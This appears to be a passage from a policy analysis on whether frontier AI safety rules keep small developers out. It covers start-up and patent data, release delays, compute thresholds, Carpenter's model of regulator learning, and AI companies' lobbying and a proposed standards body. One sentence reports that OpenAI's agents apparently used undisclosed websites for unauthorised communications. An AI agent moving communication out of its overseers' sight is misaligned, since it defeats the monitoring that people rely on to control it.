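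Keeping compliance tools cheap also depends on competition among suppliers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might approve compliance tools only if several suppliers offered them, since a few dominant suppliers could keep prices high. Frontier developers also have an advantage if they can use their own unreleased models for compliance before competitors can buy anything as good. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend giving companies that build compliance tools early access to restricted models, which would reduce that advantage.

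Some tasks would stay expensive. Certain tests need people to try to misuse a model, some training methods need human feedback, and an AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre. AI also cannot shorten a waiting period. If AI did all of the small developer's compliance work for free, the developer would save $5 million a year in the middle case, but each wait would still cost it $24–36 million.

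## Entry, investment and releases observed in AI markets

The estimates so far predict how many developers a given compliance cost would keep out. A few studies check directly whether companies and products are missing from the market. Most of these studies concern the European AI Act, the oldest of the laws, and most do not measure frontier development.

### Start-ups after the AI Act's announcement

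The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before any duties applied to makers of general-purpose models. Founders who expected compliance to be expensive might have started avoiding the EU then. In data up to 2023 from Crunchbase, a start-up database, the formation of AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States after the proposal. This difference-in-differences comparison could still reflect a boom in the United States, or a difference between the two regions in how quickly Crunchbase adds young companies.

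The boom is a serious possibility. As generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones, as Bena, Bian and Giannetti found in *Prompted to Start* (2025). Suppose that the number of new AI companies rose by 20% in the United States but by only 10% in the EU. The EU would then have fallen relative to the United States by

1 − 1.10/1.20 ≈ 8%,

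even though more Europeans were founding companies and the law had no effect.

Europe had reasons to lag that are largely unrelated to regulation. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. Fragmented capital markets and the mix of industries each accounted for about half of the gap, and regulatory stringency for about 2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The stringency index covers product markets in general, so the 2% does not measure the effect of AI rules.

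Knowing when the gap opened would help separate the explanations. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission's proposal, so its release could explain a fall that began in 2023 but not one that began in 2021. The EU's relative fall also appears in comparisons that include the rest of the world, which is evidence against a purely American cause but does not rule out European ones, such as the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

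Late recording could produce an even larger false effect. Start-up databases often add a company only when it raises money or attracts press coverage, which may be years after its founding. Suppose a database has recorded nearly all older companies, but only 70% of the American companies founded in the last two years and 50% of the European ones. European formation would appear to have fallen by

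1 − 0.50/0.70 ≈ 29%

relative to American formation, with no real change in either place. A researcher could avoid most of this error by counting, for every year, only the companies that the database had recorded within twelve months of their founding.

Even a sound estimate would provide little evidence about frontier development. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models; legislators added them during the negotiations. Most AI start-ups build applications on other companies' models, and their concern was the proposal's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring software.

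Surveys capture some effects that company counts miss. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey of European developers at small technology companies, in which a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements and 60% had not. Data handling was one of the main reasons, so privacy law probably accounts for part of this. The survey does not show whether compliance deterred entry, because companies that drop features are still in the market and founders who gave up would not have been surveyed.

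### Health devices and patents

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for an effect of the same announcement on medical devices that use AI. They tracked regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital for small AI health companies over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. The exception was a set of OECD data in which EU and non-EU countries had different averages. This is weak evidence of an effect, because European companies may have raised less money before the announcement too.

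The lack of change in approvals is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many devices approved soon after 2021 were in development before the proposal, and the Act's duties did not yet apply to them. Medical devices also already had to pass Europe's strict device rules, so a further requirement would raise the cost of entry by a smaller proportion than it would for an unregulated app. The number of AI start-ups overall could therefore have fallen even though device approvals did not change.

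Europe looks stronger in patent data. Tomić and Dragičević found that AI patent applications in 2021 were 98% above the 2016–20 average in the EU and 79% above it in the United States. The EU's lead in growth was similar among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a feature they use as a sign of quality.

They then compared the EU's AI patenting with a weighted average of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had closely tracked it before the proposal. The EU finished 3.8 percentage points above this average. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the procedure for each of eleven other countries as if it had proposed the law. The EU's gap ranked seventh of the twelve, so it is no larger than one would expect by chance.

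The comparison also has only one year of data after the proposal, and much of the research behind that year's patents must have begun earlier. European research subsidies began at about the same time and could have hidden a negative effect.

### Delayed releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, is more directly about the companies that frontier rules cover. It examines 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their release in the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

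GovAI judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of 68 cases and found a different main cause in nine, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. It relied on public sources and calls these judgements tentative. Some public explanations come from the companies themselves, which may prefer to blame a regulator when a product was not ready.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the barriers appeared greater in the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Stern's finding that device approvals sped up after the FDA published guidance also suggests that uncertainty about a rule can cause much of the delay.

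The data contain no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until two months after the data ended. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed no public release in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

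The cost of a delay also depends on which customers it affects. Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model. For a model that sells for a year, 71 days is about a fifth of the selling period. But developers could build on the model from the first day, so Anthropic lost only part of its European sales.

Delays by these four companies are very weak evidence about entry, because the data cannot include a developer that never launched a model. When Meta withholds a model from Europe, a smaller European rival may gain its customers. The same legal obstacle could also stop that rival altogether, because it has no American sales to support it while it waits. Either outcome would be consistent with the 11% figure. Using the United States as the baseline also leaves out the effect of any rule that delays a model everywhere at once,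 as an American approval requirement might.

### Who has trained above 10^26 operations

The most direct evidence would be a list of frontier developers before and after the laws. Epoch AI maintains the best public data, though most entries are estimates. Estimates labeled "likely" are meant to be accurate within a factor of 10, and those labeled "speculative" within a factor of 30. The table applies those factors to the three models with estimates above 10^26 in Epoch AI's 2026 data. It also includes Claude Opus 4, using the range from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

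| Developer | Model and release | Estimated operations | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 |

Two developers, and possibly a third, had therefore crossed the 10^26 threshold before any of the frontier laws applied. One of them, xAI, was a recent entrant, founded by Elon Musk in 2023. But every range in the table includes values below 10^26. The mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, in which case OpenAI would not be among the developers known to have crossed the threshold.

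The true number today is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI has no estimates for recent Google and Anthropic models, which include some of the most capable. It also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations in mid-2025 would have reached 10^26 about five months later.

Published counts of the companies covered by California's law disagree. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the number at five to eight, but also says the law's threshold is higher than any current model has reached. Both statements can be true only if those companies had started larger training runs but not yet finished them. From 2027, New York's filing requirement for large frontier developers could show how many have revenue above $500 million, but not how many smaller developers there are.

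Changes in the estimates can also look like changes in the market. The mid-2025 list contained 33 models above 10^25 operations from twelve developers, including start-ups such as Mistral and established companies from other fields, such as the oil company Saudi Aramco. By May 2026, according to the CSIS count, Epoch AI listed about 18. The newer data give no figure for several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose computing the older list had inferred from test scores. The drop is therefore not evidence that the European duties, which began in August 2025, drove developers out.

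Missing estimates also make it hard to check forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. Three had been identified by May 2026, and missing estimates could account for the entire difference.

### New models since the rules began to apply

Several newcomers and smaller developers have released large models since California's law took effect in January 2026. The models below are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

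| Developer | Model | Release | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large | January 2026 | American start-up |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | Established Chinese developer |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | Chinese food-delivery company |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | July 2026 | American start-up, first model |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Established Chinese developer |

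Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes Arcee as a new American start-up. Meituan entered from another field. According to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), it trained its model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, so even a company that relies on domestic chips can build at this scale.

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is the clearest case of a new American developer. The company aims its first model, Inkling, at businesses that want to customise a model, and does not present it as the strongest available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

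One can estimate how much computing Inkling took. Training requires about six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses at any one time) and each token (a word or part of a word). Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, according to IBM, and Raschka gives its training data as 45 trillion tokens. The total is therefore

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25.

This is about a ninth of the American threshold. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but these would have had to use about eight times as much computing as the original training to bring Inkling under the law. A developer that wanted only to avoid the law could have used far more computing, so the price of computing, or a choice to build a smaller model, better explains Inkling's size.

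Inkling's initial training would have stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 operations if it had used about 41 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. The company apparently did not make that 10% cut, although Europe's heavier duties have no exemption for a start-up with little revenue. This is one case, and the six-operation rule is too rough to show with certainty which side of the threshold the model is on.

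Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. By the same rule, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to pass 10^26, more than three times as many as Inkling. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, so it can't establish bunching below the threshold.

These releases show that entry near the frontier has continued, but the rules may still have deterred some companies. Most of these developers had committed to entering before the rules applied. Murati announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53, and the company took 17 months to release a model. xAI took about two years from its founding to release its first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If these times are typical, most companies that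 considered the new rules when deciding whether to enter will release their first models in 2027 or later.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

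The gap in training compute is much wider. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5 on the index, almost the same as Grok 4's 147.4 five months earlier. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computing to train. A developer can therefore compete fairly close to the frontier without coming near the American threshold, and a count of companies above 10^26 leaves out some of the leaders' nearest rivals.

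Open weights also make entry cheaper for other developers. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling partly on text produced by open-weight models, including an earlier Kimi model. Outside companies can also host an open-weight model on their own machines, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes, which spares its developer part of the cost of serving customers. But when entry is cheaper, a given compliance cost is larger relative to the other costs of entry, so companies that enter this way would be the most sensitive to a rule that covered them.

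The gap had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it widened slightly at about the time California's law took effect. The law is unlikely to be the cause, because developers below 10^26 operations have no obligations under it. Any burden would fall on the leading developers and narrow the gap.

Spending on computing is a better explanation. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate about 90 times higher. So a newcomer trying to match the leaders faced a far higher natural barrier when the state laws arrived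 than it would have three years earlier. Any comparison of entry before and after the laws would also reflect this increase.

Capability is also a poor guide to market share. China's six leading AI companies make some of the best open-weight models, but they earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue is much more concentrated than a capability gap of a few months suggests.

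Control of AI computing power also became more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Almost all of that period came before any frontier AI law applied.

### Developers that gave up

None of these data cover the companies that matter most to the deterrence argument, those that give up before releasing a model. Under California's law, the basic report is due only when a developer releases its model, so a small company that abandons a training run need not publish anything about it. A company that gives up while still raising money never comes under the law.

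The timing of an exit can also suggest the wrong cause. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported training a model with 10^25 operations in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. No frontier safety law was in force anywhere at the time. If the same thing had happened in March 2026, critics could easily have attributed it to California's frontier safety law.

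To decide whether a rule kept a company out, one would need to know:

- how much computing it planned to use, and whether that would have taken its model over a threshold
- how much money it needed and how much investors had offered
- what it expected compliance to cost, as recorded before it gave up
- whether it closed, sold itself or turned to smaller models.

The amounts a company needed and could raise are better evidence of whether compliance costs kept it out of the market than the reasons its founders give afterwards. Suppose a company needed $1 billion for computing and staff and expected to spend another $5 million on compliance. If investors offered $600 million, it would have failed even without the rule, whether or not its founders complained about regulation. If they offered $1.002 billion, it could have paid for computing and staff but not for compliance as well, so it would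 have failed because of the rule.

Investors could supply some of this information, because they see proposals from companies that never start. Janßen and colleagues got useful answers by surveying 650 app developers, one in eleven of whom had dropped a finished app because of the GDPR. But there may be only a few dozen would-be frontier developers. At the same rate, a survey of 33 of them would find about three that had given up.

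## How to tell capture from economies of scale

If a study found that a safety rule had kept small AI developers out, researchers would still have to explain why the leading developers gained. The leaders might have shaped the rule to protect themselves, which is regulatory capture. Or they might have had no influence on it and benefited from economies of scale, because they could spread the compliance cost over more revenue. Lawmakers would want to rewrite a captured rule, but if the rule was sound and its fixed cost unavoidable, they might only need to exempt or subsidize small firms.

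The economist George Stigler, who developed an influential theory of capture in the 1970s, proposed identifying capture by looking at who gains from a law. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes his advice that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a law. The reasoning is that firms can organise more easily than the public. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, enough to pay for a large lobbying campaign, while each customer loses $1 and is unlikely even to write a letter.

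Thomas found that the 1962 drug amendments hurt small firms most. Under Stigler's test, this would be evidence of capture even if no large firm had lobbied for the amendments. Carpenter thinks this inference is often wrong. He shows that a regulator could favour larger and older firms even if all firms had the same political influence and made equally good products.

### A regulator that learns

Carpenter's regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping dangerous products off the market. Each product has a danger μ, the rate at which it harms people, which the regulator cannot observe directly. During testing it sees harm accumulate as

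X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise and σ measures how strong the noise is. Patients and companies want new products, so approval brings the regulator a political benefit A. Approving a dangerous product damages its reputation, and a later recall does not repair the damage. If δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future, it would approve any product whose danger it knew to be below δA.

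In practice it has to estimate the danger. If the variance of its estimate is S₀ at the start, then after t years of testing the variance is

S(t) = 1/(1/S₀ + t/σ²).

While S(t) is large, another month of testing may change the regulator's mind, so the regulator requires an estimate well below δA. As S(t) shrinks, it accepts estimates closer to δA. It approves a product when the estimate first meets this rising limit, and some products never meet it.

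Familiar firms benefit because the regulator starts with a better idea of how careful they are. In the model, part of a product's danger comes from the product and part from the firm that makes it. The variance of the firm's part is 1 for an unknown firm and 1/(1 + M) for a firm with M approved products and no others under review, so it is 0.2 for a firm with four. Suppose, for illustration, that the product's own part has a variance of 1 and that σ² is also 1. Then S₀ is 2 for the unknown firm and 1.2 for the familiar one. The regulator needs

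1/1.2 − 1/2 = 1/3 of a year

of testing, or four months, to become as sure about the newcomer's product as it was about the familiar firm's on the first day.

Carpenter concludes that, of the products the regulator eventually approves, it approves those from familiar firms sooner on average. A familiar firm can keep this advantage even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, as long as the review is fairly short.

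The first product in a market has an advantage too, because most of the political pressure for approval comes from patients who have no treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps half of those still without a treatment that works. The first drug helps 50,000 people, the second helps 25,000 of the remaining 50,000, and the third helps 12,500. Pressure on the regulator falls with each approval, so later drugs wait longer unless they are much better. Large companies tend to enter new markets first. The public already has several capable frontier AI models, so few people would press a regulator to approve a similar one quickly.

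A regulator that learns from testing almost never approves a product immediately, and the delay also hurts small firms more than large ones, as in the earlier example of a 60- to 90-day wait.

The model treats the flow of applications as fixed, although in reality a strict regulator changes what companies choose to develop. Carpenter argues that the results would still hold if companies withheld their worst products, because the regulator would remain unsure about the rest.

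### Why large drug companies got faster approval

If Carpenter is right, large firms' advantage should be smaller among firms with the same number of earlier applications. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested this on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, though missing company data reduced the sample in some analyses. Leaving out drugs the FDA had not approved, as most earlier studies did, would have roughly halved the estimated effect of company size.

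After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the biggest companies but only 15% of those from small ones. Among companies of roughly average size, one with $5.8 billion in sales could expect approval about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion.

Controlling for the number of earlier submissions reduced the effect of sales by 31%, and controlling for mergers as well raised the reduction to 46–55%. Pressure from organised patients and press coverage of their diseases accounted for another 15–20%. Together, these factors explain up to 70% of the effect.

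Political influence did not explain the pattern well. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to American election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than domestic ones. Older companies, which should have had the best connections, waited longer. The estimated effects of lobbying differed in direction, and most became insignificant once the study controlled for earlier submissions.

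This is decent evidence that large companies were not buying faster decisions, but weak evidence about who shaped the approval rules. The lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, and Carpenter and colleagues had to apply them to the whole period. Drug companies also lobby mostly about matters such as research funding and clinical trial rules, and seldom about a particular approval. And the data cannot include drugs that small companies abandoned before applying, though a captured process might do most of its damage by discouraging those applications.

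It is also hard to separate the regulator's familiarity with a firm from the firm's familiarity with the regulator. A company making its tenth application knows what reviewers want, which is an economy of scale in compliance. Carpenter and colleagues think the regulator's knowledge matters more, because earlier submissions had a larger effect for merged companies. Their staff still knew the FDA, but the FDA had to learn about the new company's quality control. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive. Stern's work on medical devices suggests that applicants' knowledge matters too, since approvals sped up after the FDA published guidance, which gave reviewers no new information about any particular company.

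The effect of earlier submissions halved after 1992, when Congress introduced fees to pay for faster drug reviews. An AI regulator's familiarity with leading developers might therefore matter less if the regulator had enough reviewers and firm deadlines.

### Four explanations and six tests

A large-firm advantage under an AI safety rule could have any of four causes:

- Capture: incumbents shaped the rule, or the regulator's decisions, to suit themselves.
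- Economies of scale: the rule is sound, but complying costs a large firm less per unit of output.
- Familiarity: an impartial regulator decides faster about firms it knows.
- Natural barriers: computing, staff and data cost so much that few firms would compete even without the rule.

The table gives what each would lead us to expect.

| Test | Capture | Economies of scale | Familiarity | Natural barriers |
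|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties compared with the risk | Too heavy for rivals, or too light for incumbents | In proportion | In proportion | In proportion |
| Lobbying over exemptions for small firms | Incumbents oppose them | Small firms seek them; incumbents' interests vary | Newcomers care more about published criteria and deadlines | Little interest on either side |
| Incumbents' value on news of the rule | Rises | Rises if rivals are likely to leave, otherwise falls | Rises for known firms, if the rule requires approval | Falls slightly |
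| Compliance cost relative to size | Lower for incumbents, partly because the terms suit them | Lower for large firms | Lower for firms with more past applications, whatever their size | Small for every firm compared with other costs |
| Margins afterwards | Rise | Rise if rivals leave | Rise for known firms | High before and after |
| Decisions on equally safe products | Favour firms with political influence | Same for all complete applications | Favour firms with more past applications | Same for all |

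Two of the tests are weak evidence of capture. A rise in incumbents' value shows that investors expect them to gain, but not that they shaped the rule. In the earlier example of a leader and several small competitors, a common fixed cost raised the leader's profit even though nobody had lobbied for it. Changes in margins don't show that incumbents shaped the rule either, and they can have many causes unrelated to regulation.

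Evidence of economies of scale doesn't rule out capture, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would choose a rule cheaper for large firms. An incumbent may oppose a rule at first and defend it later. Carpenter quotes the economist Kip Viscusi about a US limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because newcomers would have to pay for it too.

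The best tests therefore look at how a rule came about or how officials apply it. If an incumbent opposes an exemption for small firms, or wins approval faster than an equally safe and familiar rival, that is harder to explain without capture.

### What AI companies have asked for

In August 2024, California's SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had warned the bill could harm smaller open-source developers, according to techyes' *Openai anthropic share models us ai safety institute*. Anthropic later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

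Large companies objected to the original bill on behalf of small firms, which suggests they did not see it as a valuable barrier to entry. A company trying to burden small rivals would have little reason to defend them. But a large company that dislikes a rule for its own reasons may also cite small firms because they attract more sympathy than it does.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on SB 53 a year later were closer to what the law became. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to avoid duplicating European and federal requirements. It had just announced that it would sign the European code of practice and had agreed to federal testing. If California had accepted these commitments in place of its own requirements, OpenAI would have saved the cost of complying twice. An entrant that sold only in the United States would have saved less, though the proposal would not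 have raised its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required the kind of safety framework that Anthropic already published.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company supported mandatory national safety requirements, and state legislation until Congress acted. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a recent jump in capabilities had led it to support some bills it had not endorsed before. The announcement followed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communications. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, wanted to repair its reputation, or both.

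Other large companies have lobbied the other way. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Yet Zuckerberg has acknowledged the economies of scale in compliance. Reason quotes him in 2018 as saying that "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, which might be harder for a small company starting out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also criticised warnings about AI as irresponsible. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

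The large companies therefore have different interests in regulation. A rule may help the leaders while hurting a large company that is trying to catch up, or one that supplies the whole industry.

### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has attracted the most suspicion because it is both one of the leading developers and one of the strongest advocates of regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

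Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability, instead of an approval regime, to discipline AI companies.

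Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity only if slowing down alone would achieve something. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion when both race and $9 billion when both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $14 billion. A developer that sincerely wanted a slowdown might give up $1 billion for it but not $6 billion, especially if its rival would keep racing. It would then ask for a rule that bound both, but so might a developer that cared only about keeping its lead.

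This is why public support for regulation reveals so little about motive. Suppose one starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested, and expects 80% of sincere companies and 60% of self-interested ones to support a given rule. Learning that the company supports it raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only

0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The two motives can also coexist. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself, whatever its leaders believe.

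A company's history can be better evidence than its current position. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. That work cannot have been a plan to protect Anthropic's market share, although it doesn't show that the rules he now proposes are well designed.

Voluntary action is harder to interpret. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants other companies to do the same. If this is expensive, it suggests that the company is sincere. But a law requiring such evaluators would then raise an entrant's costs without raising Anthropic's. As with the cotton dust rule, complying early can give a company an advantage over its competitors.

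Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge fits some of the principles better than others. Assessments, audits and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, so they would burden a small developer more unless the law exempted it. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one would mostly affect the leaders, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to include it. A limit that slowed every developer equally would be more useful to a leader, because it would make overtaking harder.

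Sacks has made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, which he argues would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). By CSIS's May 2026 counts, this threshold would have covered around eighteen models, compared with three under the state laws. It would probably also cover Inkling, the first model from the start-up Thinking Machines.

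A leader that wanted to burden its followers would choose a lower training-compute threshold, but a regulator could also choose one for safety reasons. A model such as DeepSeek's V3.2 can score almost as well as one trained with far more compute.

Even opposition to exemptions for small developers may not show that a company wants to limit competition, since a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The company's position on public funding for small developers' tests and audits would be more revealing. Such funding would keep the safety requirement and remove most of the cost to entrants, so a company would have reason to object if it hoped to raise its rivals' costs, but not if it cared only about safety.

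### What the other tests show so far

Whether the duties exceed the risk depends on how large the risk is, and people disagree about that. Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), so he would naturally find most new duties excessive. The enacted state laws are easier to judge. Most of their duties resemble what the leading companies already did, so they don't look like rules that incumbents inflated to keep others out.

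The Future Society's estimates suggest that compliance is more expensive for smaller developers relative to their other spending. Capture and economies of scale both predict this, so it does not help tell them apart.

Share prices have been of little use. Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and companies such as Google and Meta earn most of their money outside AI. If a rule added $10 billion to the value of a $3 trillion company's AI business, the company's shares would rise by about 0.3%, less than they often move on an ordinary day. Profit margins will be just as hard to interpret while computing costs and revenue are changing quickly.

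The United States has no approval system for frontier models, so there are no approval decisions to compare. The closest cases came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Simple capture does not predict decisions against two leading developers. Informal negotiation may still favour companies with good contacts in Washington, but this can't be checked because no small developer has gone through the same process.

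### A standards body founded by the leaders

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

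The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Stan gives no details of how the body would enforce its standards.

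Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leaders choosing them. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it also has an interest in the outcome. His objection could still be right, because capture is easiest when three companies write the standards for their own industry.

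The plan's history is some evidence against capture. The companies first wanted federal oversight, and gave up on it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Companies that simply wanted to write their own rules would have had less reason to invite a federal supervisor. But federal backing might also have made the standards compulsory for competitors, and so a stronger barrier to entry.

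Without that backing, the body cannot prevent a non-member from releasing a model. Its standards would deter entry only if customers, insurers or governments began to require them. The effect would then depend on how the body was funded. If it cost $100 million a year and ten members paid equal shares, an entrant with $100 million in other fixed costs would pay $10 million, raising its fixed costs by 10%. If members paid in proportion to revenue, an entrant with $20 million in sales in a $100 billion industry would pay only $20,000.

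Even with fair fees, the founders would keep the advantage of familiarity. The body's staff would learn their work largely by testing the founders' models. By Carpenter's reasoning, they would then need longer to reach the same confidence in a newcomer's model, even if they treated every applicant impartially. An observer might mistake the founders' faster approvals for capture. To tell the difference, one would need to compare how long the body took to review models from two groups of companies equally unfamiliar to its staff: founders or their allies, and everyone else.

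### Capture that weakens a rule

Companies can also capture a rule by making it too weak. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. An AI body without a law to enforce or an agency above it would have much less power over its members.

A rule can be weak even when every company complies with it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system and controls much of the evidence about its safety. Customers will buy only if the company provides a required level of documentation. The company meets that level exactly, then decides how much to spend on actually reducing harm. Its effort is

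e = (λF/k)(H + Δ),

where λF is the scale of penalties, k is the cost of reducing harm, H reflects how likely the documentation and the customer's own monitoring are to expose the company to a penalty, and Δ is the additional exposure from an independent audit. Customers who cannot easily switch suppliers monitor less, because they can do little about what they find. This lowers H, and the company makes less effort.

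In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. The documentation is the same in every row.

| Setting | Effort to reduce harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch supplier, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with an independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

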